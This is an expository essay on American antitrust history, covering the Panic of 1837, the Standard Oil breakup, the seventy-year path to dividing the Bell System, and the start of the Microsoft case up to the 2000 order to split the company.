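In May 1837, two months after Jackson left office, banks across the country stopped paying coin for their notes. Many historians blamed Jackson, arguing that state banks lent recklessly once the Bank could no longer restrain them, which produced a boom and then a collapse. Hammond thought the crisis was worldwide and would have happened anyway, but that a healthy national bank would have curbed the inflation before it and made the collapse less severe.

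There was certainly a boom between 1832 and 1836, when the stock of money rose from $150 million to $276 million and wholesale prices rose by about half. In *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969), as Sylla explains, the economist Peter Temin asked where the extra money had come from. Money could grow because the country had more coin, because banks kept less coin for each dollar of notes and deposits (a lower reserve ratio), or because the public held more bank money and less coin. If the old account were right, the reserve ratio should have fallen after the veto, but Temin found that it was the same in 1836 as in 1832.

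The money supply grew because more silver coin stayed in the country. American merchants had long shipped Mexican silver to China to pay for Chinese goods. In the 1830s the Chinese needed a way to pay British merchants for opium, so they accepted claims on British buyers of American cotton instead of silver. British investment also kept silver in the United States when rising prices would otherwise have drawn it out, which prolonged the boom. Temin traced the panic to the Bank of England, which began to tighten credit in mid-1836 to protect its gold. Cotton prices fell, trading firms failed, and depositors and noteholders ran on the banks that had lent to those firms.

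Sylla accepts Temin's explanation of the boom. That explanation refutes the claim that state banks became more reckless. An active national bank might still have offset some of the silver's effect by calling for payment of state banks' notes, so part of Hammond's view still stands. Sylla is less persuaded that Jackson had no part in the panic, mainly because of later research on how the government handled its own money.

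From August 1836 Jackson's Treasury required buyers of federal land to pay in coin. Congress had also voted to share out the federal surplus among the states, and the Treasury began moving balances between banks to prepare. Rousseau (2002), in *Jacksonian Monetary Policy, Specie Flows, and the Panic of 1837*, argues that these transfers and the demand for coin in the West drained New York's largest banks and mattered more to the panic than any shock from abroad. According to Sylla's summary of an earlier version of the study, coin reserves at the city's banks fell from $5.9 million in August 1836 to $1.5 million just before they stopped payment in May 1837.

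On this evidence, the veto did not cause the Panic of 1837, but the removal of the deposits may have contributed to it. The Second Bank had moved federal money around the country through its own branches. Once the money was in separate state banks, the Treasury could move it only by withdrawing it from one bank and depositing it in another. It is uncertain whether the Second Bank would have coped better, because it never had to move a surplus as large as the one the Treasury then faced.

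## Breaking up a company by court order: Standard Oil

A court breaks up a company by ruling that it has violated the law and ordering it to give up some of its parts. Jackson didn't need to sue the Second Bank because it had to ask for a new charter, but a lawsuit works even against a company that needs nothing from the government, provided the government can win. The best-known example is the American case against Standard Oil, which controlled most of the country's oil refining from the late 1870s until the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911.

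### Railroads, refineries and pipelines

John D. Rockefeller and his partners formed the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, mainly into kerosene for lamps. According to *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019), the company's share of the American industry rose during the 1870s from about 4 per cent to 90 per cent. A Standard executive later testified that the company had done about 10 per cent of the country's refining in 1870 and probably 75 per cent in 1888. Historians usually put its share in 1911 at about 64 per cent. By then, new oil fields had let in rivals such as Gulf and the Texas Company.

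Standard had no special technology at the start, and a new refinery was cheap to build. Lamoreaux, following the economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, traces Standard's rise to railroad freight charges. In 1872 the railroads that served the oil region wanted to stop undercutting one another, so they planned to have a group of leading refiners, called the South Improvement Company, divide the oil traffic among the railroads. In return, each member would get a discount on its own freight (a rebate) and a payment on the freight of refiners outside the group (a drawback), so outside refiners would have subsidized their competitors whenever they shipped oil.

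Oil producers opposed the plan violently, and the railroads never put it into effect. But for several months the refiners outside the group expected to be ruined, and Rockefeller used that time to buy out those in Cleveland. The government's complaint alleged that by 1872 Standard had acquired all but three or four of the city's thirty-five or forty refineries, according to the Supreme Court's opinion (*Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U S*, 1911, FindLaw). Standard then merged secretly with refiners in other cities. It became such a large customer of the railroads that it could demand rebates without any such plan, and it gained control of the pipelines that took crude oil to the main refining centres.

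Kerosene did not become more expensive as a result. The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents during the 1870s, and then stayed roughly level, adjusted for inflation, into the next century. People at the time attributed the fall to new wells. Lamoreaux argues that critics objected mostly to how Standard treated its competitors and to what it might do with its money in politics. In 1896, for example, Standard gave $250,000 to the Republican presidential campaign against William Jennings Bryan.

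### How Standard escaped Ohio

Ohio, like most states, did not let one company own shares in another. In January 1882 Standard's lawyers got round this with a trust covering forty companies, whose owners exchanged their shares for certificates.

Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to dissolve Standard Oil of Ohio for breaking the terms of its charter. Mark Hanna, a businessman who managed Republican campaigns, wrote to him that the lawsuit was a great mistake for a man in line for promotion. Watson persisted and won in 1892, but the court only ordered the company to leave the trust, though it could have revoked its charter. The trustees then moved the shares of sixty-four of the trust's companies into some of its other twenty, which they and their families or associates largely owned. When Ohio went back to court over this evasion in 1897, Standard changed its legal home.

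New Jersey had rewritten its company law to allow holding companies, and it earned fees and taxes from every company that registered there. In 1899 the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its own shares for those of the other Standard companies. Meagher's *Corporate Law, Antitrust, and the History of Democratic Control* describes how suits to revoke charters died out once large companies could choose among states that competed for them. The Second Bank had survived the same way, by taking a charter from Pennsylvania. Only the federal government could pursue Standard across state lines.

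### The Sherman Act and the sugar case

Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890. Its first section outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" between the states or with foreign countries. The second makes it an offence to monopolize any part of that trade, or to try to. Congress took these terms from the common law, the body of rules that English and American judges had built up case by case. Under the common law, a judge would refuse to enforce a contract that restrained trade unreasonably, but the government had no right to sue until the Act gave it one.

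In *United States v. E. C. Knight* (1895), the Supreme Court left the five-year-old Sherman Act with little force. The American Sugar Refining Company had bought its competitors and held 98 per cent of the country's sugar-refining capacity. The Court ruled that manufacturing was not commerce, so Congress's power over trade between the states did not cover the purchase. It later ruled that agreements among competing railroads to fix rates were illegal. Competitors therefore seemed to be breaking the law if they agreed on prices but not if they merged. Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 firms merged into nearly 160 combinations.

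In the sugar case, the Court hinted that the result might have been different if the government's lawyers had shown that the purchase restrained trade. The government could have tested the ruling's limits with another case, but President William McKinley, who took office in 1897, never tried. His administration brought three antitrust cases, none against a manufacturer.

### What investors expected from Roosevelt

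An anarchist shot McKinley on 6 September 1901, and Vice President Theodore Roosevelt, who had criticized the trusts as governor of New York, succeeded him eight days later. Congress, the courts and the attorney general stayed the same. Baker, Frydman and Hilt (2020), in *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, used this sudden change of president to measure how much the president's own attitude mattered. They compared twenty-four companies that had recently taken part in mergers, and so had most to fear from the Sherman Act, with twenty-four that had not. For each company they estimated how its share price normally moved with the market, then measured how far it departed from that pattern on four days when the news about the presidency changed.

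| September 1901 | News | Average change in share prices | Extra change for recently merged firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | McKinley has been shot | −6.2% | −1.75 points |
| 9 | Doctors expect him to recover | +3.3% | +1.97 points |
| 13 | He is close to death | −5.1% | −1.41 points |
| 16 | Roosevelt promises to continue his policies | +4.9% | +1.97 points |

The fall on 13 September is the most informative. Investors had known about the shooting for a week, so fear of anarchists could hardly explain it, but they had just learned that Roosevelt would be president. The average fall after six other shootings of presidents was only 1.6 per cent.

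The sample is small and leaves out Standard Oil, whose shares did not trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Roosevelt also differed from McKinley on tariffs and perhaps on labour, which could also have moved share prices. Adjusting for firms' exposure to trade barely changed the results, but the test for labour policy was too imprecise to settle much. The prices also reflect only what investors expected. For later years, Baker and colleagues found that the merged firms' return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to other firms, though they warn that the accounts from this period are patchy.

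Roosevelt soon broke his promise. In November 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan had put two competing railroads, the Northern Pacific and the Great Northern, under a $300 million holding company called Northern Securities. Roosevelt asked Attorney General Philander Knox to study the matter in secret, and Knox concluded that a better-argued case could succeed despite the sugar ruling. When Knox announced the suit in February 1902, recently merged firms lost another 1.3 per cent of their market value relative to other firms. Morgan went to the White House and said, "send your man to my man and they can fix it up."

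In 1904 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Northern Securities, a holding company chartered in New Jersey, violated the Sherman Act. A New Jersey charter no longer protected such companies from federal law, and Standard Oil was one too.

### The case against Standard

The journalist Ida Tarbell had meanwhile made Standard the most notorious of the trusts. Her history of the company, serialized in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 and published as a book in 1904, described the rebates, the secret mergers and, in a chapter called "Cutting to Kill", how Standard cut prices in one town at a time to ruin local competitors. She had reasons to dislike the company. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of Predatory Pricing*, which rejects the price-cutting charge, points out that Standard had driven her brother's employer out of refining. But the Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency founded in 1903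 to investigate large companies, confirmed much of what she had written about freight. It found that Standard was still receiving what amounted to rebates long after Congress had outlawed them in 1887. Congress then closed the loophole.

On 15 November 1906 the government sued the New Jersey company, seventy other firms and seven individuals, including Rockefeller, in a federal court in Missouri. It accused them of a conspiracy going back to 1870 that used rebates, control of pipelines, local price cutting, spying on competitors and bogus independent companies. Standard's lawyers answered that the company had grown by lawful competition and business genius, and had made oil cheaper and easier to buy. They conceded that the record might contain some wrongdoing, but said it was exceptional and that other firms had done the same.

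The evidence filled twenty-three volumes and about 12,000 pages. In 1909 four judges found unanimously for the government. They held that the transfer of shares to the New Jersey company in 1899 was an illegal combination and an act of monopolization. Their decree barred that company from voting its shares in thirty-seven subsidiaries and the subsidiaries from paying it dividends.

### The rule of reason

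The Supreme Court upheld the breakup on 15 May 1911. All nine justices agreed with that result, but they did not all agree on what the Act meant. The government argued that the Act prohibited every restraint of trade and left judges no discretion. Chief Justice Edward White replied that it did not define the term and, read literally, could forbid almost any business contract. He concluded that judges had to ask whether a restraint was unreasonable, as they had under the common law. This approach became known as the rule of reason. Justice John Marshall Harlan objected that the Court was adding an exception for reasonable restraints that Congress had not written.

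White applied the rule to Standard in two steps. Bringing so many companies and so much capital under one owner raised a presumption that the owner meant to keep others out of the trade. Standard's treatment of its competitors then made the presumption conclusive. Because size alone was not enough, United States Steel, which had treated its rivals less harshly, escaped a breakup in 1920.

Later lawyers, above all Robert Bork, read the rule of reason as a test of harm to consumers. Lamoreaux calls this a misreading, because White made no attempt to measure what Standard's customers had lost and wrote about the people it had driven from the business. She is right about how White decided the case, but Bork's reading has some basis in the opinion, since White named higher prices among the evils that the law against monopoly was meant to prevent.

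### Did Standard prey on its rivals?

White relied on Standard's conduct, so the verdict looks weaker if Standard did not behave as the government said. In *Predatory Price Cutting*, McGee (1958) disputed the best-known charge, that Standard sold below cost to ruin competitors and then raised its prices. He argued that a company with 75 per cent of a market sells three times as much as all its rivals together, so if it sells below cost it loses about three times as much as they do. The rivals can shut their plants and wait, and even if they go bankrupt, somebody can buy the plants cheaply and reopen them when prices recover. Buying the rivals at once would be cheaper, since the buyer can pay them more than their businesses are worth under competition and start collecting monopoly profits immediately.

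McGee then searched the trial record and found that Standard had acquired 123 refineries, often keeping the former owners on as managers or shareholders. He found little evidence that it had cut prices against other refiners. He admitted that his colleague Aaron Director had predicted this by logic before either of them looked at the facts. The article became very influential. Giocoli (2022), in *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation*, notes that Bork and a co-author relied on just two authorities, Director and McGee, when they opened their campaign against existing antitrust law in *Fortune* magazine. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, re-examined the trial record and disputed McGee's reading.

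The railroad rebates are a better reply, because they do not depend on a price war. McGee explained why Standard would rather buy its rivals than fight them, but not why the rivals sold at prices they thought too low. Granitz and Klein point out that a firm outside a cartel normally does well, since it can sell for slightly less than the members do. The Cleveland refiners could not expect to do this if they were going to pay more than the members for freight. The railroads' rates would have done the damage, so Standard would have lost nothing.

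Some historians, including Alfred Chandler, have seen the rebates as a fair discount for a customer that was cheap to serve. That may explain part of the discount on Standard's own oil, but it cannot explain a payment on oil that competitors shipped. McGee left the rebates out of his study, saying only that he believed people had misunderstood them too.

### What the breakup changed

The 1909 decree had also barred the companies from interstate trade until they dissolved the combination. The Supreme Court dropped this ban because stopping shipments from such a large supplier might have hurt the public. It also gave Standard six months to comply instead of thirty days. The company's structural power therefore softened the terms of the breakup but did not prevent it.

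The New Jersey company complied by giving its shares in the subsidiaries to its own shareholders, in proportion to what each of them held. This undid the 1899 transfer, which the judges had found illegal. Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the parent company, therefore received about a quarter of its stake in each subsidiary. The subsidiaries already had their own refineries, staff and sales districts, so nobody had to find new operators for them.

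The successor companies also had little reason to compete with one another. In 1917 the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had created three years earlier to police unfair competition, reported that they were still selling gasoline in separate territories, and it blamed their common shareholders. The encyclopedia entry *Standard Oil v. United States* concludes that little changed. Shares in the new companies rose sharply within a year, making Rockefeller richer. The rise suggests that investors did not expect a price war among the successors. But demand for gasoline was also growing fast as people bought cars, and investors could now see the profits of companies whose accounts the parent had kept private.

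Other research on share prices points the same way but does not settle the matter. Baker and colleagues cite a 1977 study of forced dissolutions among earlier work that often found modest or negligible effects from antitrust enforcement. They add that investors had usually expected these events, so prices may have adjusted long before the ruling. Oil prices don't help much in judging the breakup's effect either, because kerosene had been cheap under the monopoly, and after 1911 the car and new oil fields changed the market far more than any court could.

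The clearest change was that the successor companies now made their own decisions. Before the breakup, Standard's directors in New York had refused to pay for equipment to "crack" heavy oil into gasoline, a process that chemists at the Indiana subsidiary had developed. After the breakup, the Indiana company's board approved the equipment, and other refiners soon paid for licences to use the process. Common ownership of the companies also declined as shareholders sold their stock or left it to their heirs. By the late 1920s several successors were selling gasoline in one another's territories. The New Jersey and New York companies, which became Exxon and Mobil, stayed apart until 1999, when the government let them merge on condition that they sold more than 2,400 filling stations.

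## Tolerating a monopoly for seventy years, then dividing it: the Bell System

The government's lawsuit against Standard Oil took less than five years, but dividing the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, took seventy. In the meantime the government tried a negotiated promise, wartime control, price regulation and a settlement that gave away the company's patents. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) owned the Bell System. Its operating companies ran the local telephone lines, its long-distance division linked the cities, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. From 1925 Bell Laboratories did the research.

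### A promise instead of a lawsuit

Rival telephone companies appeared in 1894, and AT&T first tried to outbuild them. Growth in the number of telephones rose from 6 to 20 per cent a year, according to Janson and Yoo's *The Wires Go to War* (2013). By 1907 AT&T's share of telephones had fallen to about half, and its profits had fallen too. J. P. Morgan's banking interests took over the company and made Theodore Vail its president. Vail offered to buy the rivals. If an owner refused to sell, AT&T offered to stop competing and to connect the rival to its long-distance lines, provided the rival promised not to expand. Vail argued in public that every subscriber should be able to call every other, and he dropped AT&T's opposition to rate regulation.

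The rivals complained to the Justice Department, which at first judged each purchase separately. In 1912 it grew suspicious and asked AT&T to hold off until after the presidential election. President Woodrow Wilson's new administration then negotiated a settlement, and on 19 December 1913 AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the attorney general a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment. The trade press article *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* (Broadband Breakfast) lists its three promises. AT&T would sell its stake of about 30 per cent in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. It would stop buying competing telephone companies when the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, objected. And it would let independent local companies use its long-distance lines. Wilson called the offer "very gratifying" in a letter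 to his attorney general, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913).

AT&T kept everything it had already bought and could still buy local companies that did not compete with it, so critics have called the commitment toothless. Janson and Yoo think it slowed the mergers more than the critics allow. Their view has some support, because the next push for mergers came from the government.

### Federal control, 1918–1919

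Since 1913, Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted the government to own the telephones, as most European governments did. In July 1918 Congress allowed the president to take over the telephone and telegraph lines for the rest of the war, after the administration warned of spies and a possible telegraph strike. Federal control began at the end of that month, just over three months before the armistice.

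The government now had legal control of the telephones, but the Post Office had nobody who could run a network, so Burleson ordered the companies' staff to carry on under the same managers. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Under a generous contract with AT&T, the government guaranteed the company's dividend of $8 a share and took on the risk of any loss. Burleson shared Vail's belief in a single national system. He told competing companies to draw up plans to combine, and he approved thirty-four such mergers.

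Rates rose because costs had risen. AT&T's payroll grew from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and by 1917 the price of copper was double its 1914 level. Before the takeover, AT&T had to ask each state's regulators for permission to raise rates, whereas Burleson could raise them everywhere by order. He approved a fee for connecting a new telephone, a 20 per cent rise in long-distance rates and higher local rates, together worth about $50 million. Regulators in ten states won injunctions against the local increases, but in June 1919 the Supreme Court ruled that the government's war powers covered local rates too. The system still lost money, and the Treasury paid the companies about $13 million.

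By then hardly anyone outside the Post Office wanted government control to continue. Consumers had expected lower rates from an operator that did not need a profit. State regulators had lost their main power. The unions had found the government a harder employer than AT&T, because Burleson held that strikes against the government were illegitimate. To keep the system permanently, the government would also have had to buy it. A document from Wilson's presidency, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, put the physical value of the Bell property alone at about $1.2 billion and named the expense as the main public objection.

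The owners got their lines back at midnight on 31 July 1919, and the new rates stayed in force for up to four more months. Janson and Yoo conclude that the episode ended serious calls for public ownership of the telephones. The historians John and Laborie write that the army Signal Corps's wartime telephone project also helped discredit the idea.

### The regulated monopoly

Policymakers came to regard the telephone as a natural monopoly, meaning that one company could serve everybody more cheaply than several could. The evidence was mixed. Kingsbury told Congress in 1919 that profit per telephone fell as a city's system grew. An operator could reach only about 10,000 lines on a switchboard, so a growing city needed more switchboards, connected by expensive cables. Government figures for 1916 also show that larger systems cost more per telephone. But they do not show that two systems in one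 city would have been cheaper than one, since both would have needed wires along the same streets.

By 1934 AT&T's market share had climbed back to 80 per cent. But the share of farms with a telephone had fallen from 39 per cent in 1920 to a quarter during the Depression, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The Communications Act of 1934 made it national policy to offer telephone service to everyone as far as possible, at reasonable charges. It created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to supervise interstate calls and left local rates to the states. In practice, AT&T kept its monopoly in return for accepting limits on its prices and extending its service.

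Regulators set rates high enough to cover AT&T's costs and a return on its investment. Those costs included whatever the operating companies paid Western Electric for equipment. AT&T therefore had little reason to look for a cheaper supplier, and outside manufacturers had almost no other customers.

### The Defense Department and the decree of 1956

On 14 January 1949 the government sued under the Sherman Act to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents for reasonable fees. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Bell System then had 85 per cent of local telephone facilities, 98 per cent of long-distance facilities and more than 90 per cent of equipment production.

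The Defense Department sided with AT&T. Bell Labs had worked on around a thousand military projects in the Second World War, including radar, and the Bell System ran the Sandia laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. In early 1952 AT&T, with the department's support, got the lawsuit frozen on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed the company. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, AT&T lobbied the government to drop the case. Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the company to suggest concessions it could make "with no real injury". In mid-1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

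The two sides settled by consent decree on 24 January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications. It also had to license its existing patents free of charge to all but three large companies, which already had licensing agreements with it, and to license later patents at reasonable fees. Investors seem to have thought the terms mild. Early in 1954 AT&T's shares rose about 11 per cent more than the market's movements would explain, with a sharp jump around the time Brownell met the company's managers. The shares hardly moved when the decree came.

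Stanley Barnes, one of the officials behind the settlement, argued that confining AT&T to a regulated industry was enough to stop it from overcharging. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the settlement "devoid of merit" because Western Electric was still the operating companies' exclusive supplier.

### What the free patents did

The decree released 7,820 patents, about 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force. Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other inventors built on them by counting citations, since a new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on even when those are free to use. They used only Bell patents published before the 1949 lawsuit, because the case could not have influenced AT&T's decision to file them. They matched 4,533 of these with about 70,000 patents held by others that had the same publication year, technical class and number of citations up to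 1949.

Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups of patents equally often. From 1955, when the terms of a settlement were already becoming known, they cited the Bell patents more. The increase was 17 per cent over five years, or about 1,000 extra citations. Most of it came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for large, old companies. In the journal version of the study, also called *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) describe the gain in innovation as lasting.

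Citations are an imperfect measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them, but the matching is careful and the timing fits the settlement well. More importantly, all the extra innovation came from the roughly 58 per cent of patents that were mainly useful outside telecommunications, in fields such as electronics and computing. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase within telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit concerned. Manufacturers could now copy Bell's equipment without paying, but AT&T's power came from controlling access to customers, which the decree did not change. Its operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones to their lines.

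### MCI and the second lawsuit

The first serious challenge to AT&T's long-distance monopoly came from Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), a small company that wanted to send calls between Chicago and St Louis by radio. Microwave towers were much cheaper to build than a cable along the whole route. In 1969 the FCC allowed MCI to sell private lines, which connect a single customer's offices. In the mid-1970s MCI began to offer ordinary long-distance calls. The FCC ordered it to stop, but a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1977.

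MCI still needed AT&T's local lines, because nearly every call began and ended on one. It sued in 1974, accusing AT&T of delaying and refusing connections. A jury awarded it $600 million in 1980, which antitrust law tripled to $1.8 billion, but an appeals court later overturned most of the award.

The Justice Department filed its own suit in November 1974. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) summarizes the charges that AT&T had refused to connect competing long-distance companies to its local networks, refused to connect equipment that Western Electric had not made, and steered the operating companies' purchases to Western Electric. AT&T was then the country's largest private employer, with about a million workers.

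### Where to cut

When the trial opened in 1981, William Baxter, a Stanford law professor, had just become head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. He believed that a company with a regulated monopoly, unable to raise its regulated price, could use the monopoly to take over a neighbouring business where nobody limited its profits. AT&T could do this by giving rivals poor connections to its network, or none. Regulators had tried for decades to stop such conduct with rules, but they had to catch the company each time, and it knew the network much better than they did, so Baxter wanted to remove its motive instead.

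Baxter therefore separated the part of AT&T's business that had to be a monopoly from the parts that did not. Almost every home had a single telephone line, and a competitor could not afford to lay another, so the local networks would remain monopolies under state regulation. MCI had shown that long-distance service could be competitive, and many firms could make telephones and switches. If the local companies were owned separately from AT&T's long-distance and equipment businesses, they would gain nothing by turning away MCI or buying overpriced equipment from Western Electric. The court had instead divided Standard Oil along the lines of its existing subsidiaries, many of which did the same work in different territories.

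The plan was weak because it assumed the boundary would not move. If a new technology let competitors reach customers without the local wires, the rules that kept local companies out of other businesses would start to protect AT&T and MCI from competition.

### Weinberger, Baxter and Greene

In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the case, arguing that the military depended on AT&T's network and that a single company could plan it, and restore it after an attack, better than several could. Others in President Ronald Reagan's administration also wanted the case to end. Attorney General William French Smith, who had been a director of a Bell company, had stepped aside, as had his deputy, so the decision fell to Baxter. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, Baxter resisted steady pressure to settle and said that he would litigate "to the eyeballs". Reagan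 did not order him to stop.

Harold Greene, the federal judge trying the case, increased the pressure on AT&T in September 1981 by refusing to dismiss the suit. AT&T had asked for dismissal after the government presented its evidence, but Greene wrote that the evidence showed antitrust violations over a long period and that AT&T still had to rebut it. AT&T's defence drew on Bell Labs' reputation. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the United States of America v. American Telephone & Telegraph* lists expert testimony from the physicists Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow and names innovation at Bell Labs as a main theme. By the end of the year, AT&T's directors had authorized a settlement.

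On 8 January 1982, AT&T and the government announced a settlement under which AT&T would give up its local operating companies and keep Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance network. Because the agreement formally replaced the 1956 decree, AT&T was also free to enter other industries, including computing. A 1974 law required Judge Greene to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. He insisted on changes that strengthened the local companies, such as giving them the profitable Yellow Pages directories. The court entered the revised decree on 24 August 1982, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992).

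On 1 January 1984 the operating companies became part of seven independent regional companies, soon nicknamed the Baby Bells. They had to give every long-distance company connections as good as AT&T's, and they could not make equipment or offer long-distance service between regions.

### Why the security argument worked only once

The Defense Department asked for much the same thing in both cases, but the two lawsuits threatened different parts of the company. In 1949 the government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and break it up, which would have disrupted a major military contractor. The 1982 settlement left Western Electric and Bell Labs with AT&T. The military lost only the common ownership of local and long-distance lines, and the decree partly made up for this by requiring the regional companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.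 Antitrust officials could therefore meet much of the security objection in 1982 by choosing where to divide the company, but this would not have saved the 1949 plan, which aimed to break up the contractor itself.

The officials differed as well. Brownell invited AT&T to name its own terms, and the Justice Department then accepted similar ones. Baxter cared more about dividing the company than about settling early. His determination might not have been enough if Reagan had overruled him, so the defence also failed because Reagan chose not to intervene.

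How far each case had gone probably mattered most to AT&T. In 1956 no court had heard the evidence, so the government could give up most of its demands in private and AT&T risked little by waiting. By the end of 1981 a judge had heard the government's whole case in public and thought it strong. The Defense Department's support could not protect AT&T from his verdict, or from the private lawsuits that would follow if he ruled against it. AT&T also had something to gain from a settlement, since the 1956 decree was keeping it out of the computer business. The security argument seems to have persuaded officials who could still drop the case quietly, but it lost much of its force once a court was going to decide.

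### Prices and innovation after 1984

Long-distance calls became much cheaper after the breakup, while monthly charges for local service rose, but it is hard to say how much the breakup contributed. Regulators had long kept local bills low by making long-distance callers pay part of the cost of local lines. The FCC moved much of this cost to a fixed monthly charge on each line, which would have pushed prices in the same directions even if AT&T had not been broken up. AT&T's share of long-distance service, a clearer sign of competition, fell from about 85 per cent in the 1970s to about half by the mid-1990s.

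The equipment market opened quickly. Watzinger and Schnitzer cite figures showing that Western Electric's share of the equipment the former Bell regional companies bought fell from 92 per cent in 1982 to 58 per cent in 1986. At first AT&T's shareholders owned the regional companies too, as Standard Oil's had owned its successors, but the regional managers were soon buying from other suppliers.

Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the breakup's effect on innovation by comparing American inventors' patents in technologies where Bell had been active with those in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, patenting in Bell's technologies grew by 19 per cent relative to the others, or about 1,065 extra patents a year between 1982 and 1990, though the statistical margin is wide, from 7 to 31 per cent. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 per cent, or roughly 107 patents a year, but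 the number of its most important patents did not fall, and other companies more than made up the difference. New patents also covered a wider range of technical approaches.

Research spending in the industry also jumped after the breakup, which makes it less likely that patents rose only because firms were patenting more of what they already did. It is harder to rule out that telecommunications would have taken off in the 1980s anyway, as computers and optical fibre spread, since no comparison group can match it exactly. The contrast with 1956 strengthens the case that the breakup caused the gain. Free access to AT&T's patents had produced no measurable gain inside telecommunications while AT&T controlled the customers, and the gain appeared there once it lost them. Watzinger and Schnitzer also applied their method to the breakup of Standard Oil and found that oil patents rose by about 15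 per cent, which fits with Standard's directors having turned down the cracking process.

The main estimate covers only the first years after the breakup. In 1996 AT&T spun off Western Electric's business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent, which shrank badly after 2000. Patents from the 1980s cannot show whether the country lost fundamental research that only a rich monopoly would have paid for.

### The regional companies merge

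Greene supervised the decree until the Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced it. Congress wanted local and long-distance companies to enter each other's markets. The Act let the regional companies offer long-distance service in their own territories once they had opened their local networks to competitors, and they won permission state by state between 1999 and 2003.

The regional companies also began to buy one another. Southwestern Bell, renamed SBC, bought those of California and the Midwest in the late 1990s. In 2005 it bought AT&T, by then mainly a long-distance company, and took its name. It bought BellSouth at the end of 2006. Bell Atlantic merged with the New York and New England company in 1997, became Verizon in 2000 and bought MCI in 2006. A newer firm, Qwest, bought the remaining regional company. By the end of 2006, three companies owned the businesses of the original seven.

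Baxter's line between local and long-distance service therefore lasted between fifteen and twenty years, just short of the twenty-year test for a lasting result. But the mergers did not restore the old monopoly. Although the new AT&T and Verizon mostly served different territories, by 2006 many of their customers could replace the local line with a mobile telephone or cable service. Manufacturers could sell telephones directly to the public, and no company regained the power to decide which equipment Americans could connect to the network.

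## When courts stop short of a breakup: Microsoft, Google and Meta

The Bell System was the last big monopoly that an American lawsuit broke up. The government has since tried to break up Microsoft, Google and Meta. A judge ordered Microsoft to be broken up in 2000, but an appeals court threw out the order, and the government settled for rules on the company's conduct. Two judges later refused to break up Google, and a third ruled that Meta had no monopoly.

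### How Windows kept out its rivals

In the late 1990s Microsoft's Windows had more than 95 per cent of the market for operating systems on ordinary personal computers. An operating system runs a computer's basic functions, and other programs depend on it. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained why a rival needed more than a better operating system to win customers. Buyers wanted a system that ran many applications, and software developers wanted to write for the system with the most buyers. Windows had more than 70,000 applications, while IBM's competing system, OS/2, had about 2,500 at its peak. Buyers did not need all 70,000, but they could not know which ones they would want later, so Windows was the safest choice.

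Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more useful to each customer as others adopt it. The judges called the result the "applications barrier to entry". They accepted that Windows might have won its position fairly, and the case concerned what Microsoft did to keep it.

Netscape Navigator, the leading web browser, and Java, a programming technology from Sun Microsystems, threatened the barrier. Both ran on several operating systems and offered developers ready-made functions that they would otherwise have taken from Windows. If developers came to rely on either one, their programs would run on any computer that had it, and buyers would have less reason to choose Windows.

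Microsoft acted before that could happen. It barred computer makers from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, from new machines, and it mixed the browser's code into Windows. It made deals with internet providers that kept Navigator away from their customers. It also misled Java developers into writing programs that ran only on Windows, and pressed the chipmaker Intel to stop helping Sun.

Microsoft argued that the government contradicted itself by calling Navigator a threat to Windows while leaving browsers out of the market in which it measured Microsoft's share. The judges disagreed. Navigator could not yet replace an operating system, so it did not limit the price of Windows, but a monopolist can break the law by suppressing a threat while it is still small.

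### The order to split the company

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson heard the case without a jury and published his findings of fact on 5 November 1999. Settlement talks failed after nearly four months. In April 2000 Jackson ruled that Microsoft had broken the Sherman Act, and on 7 June he ordered it to split into two companies. One would keep Windows and the other would take everything else, including Internet Explorer and Office.

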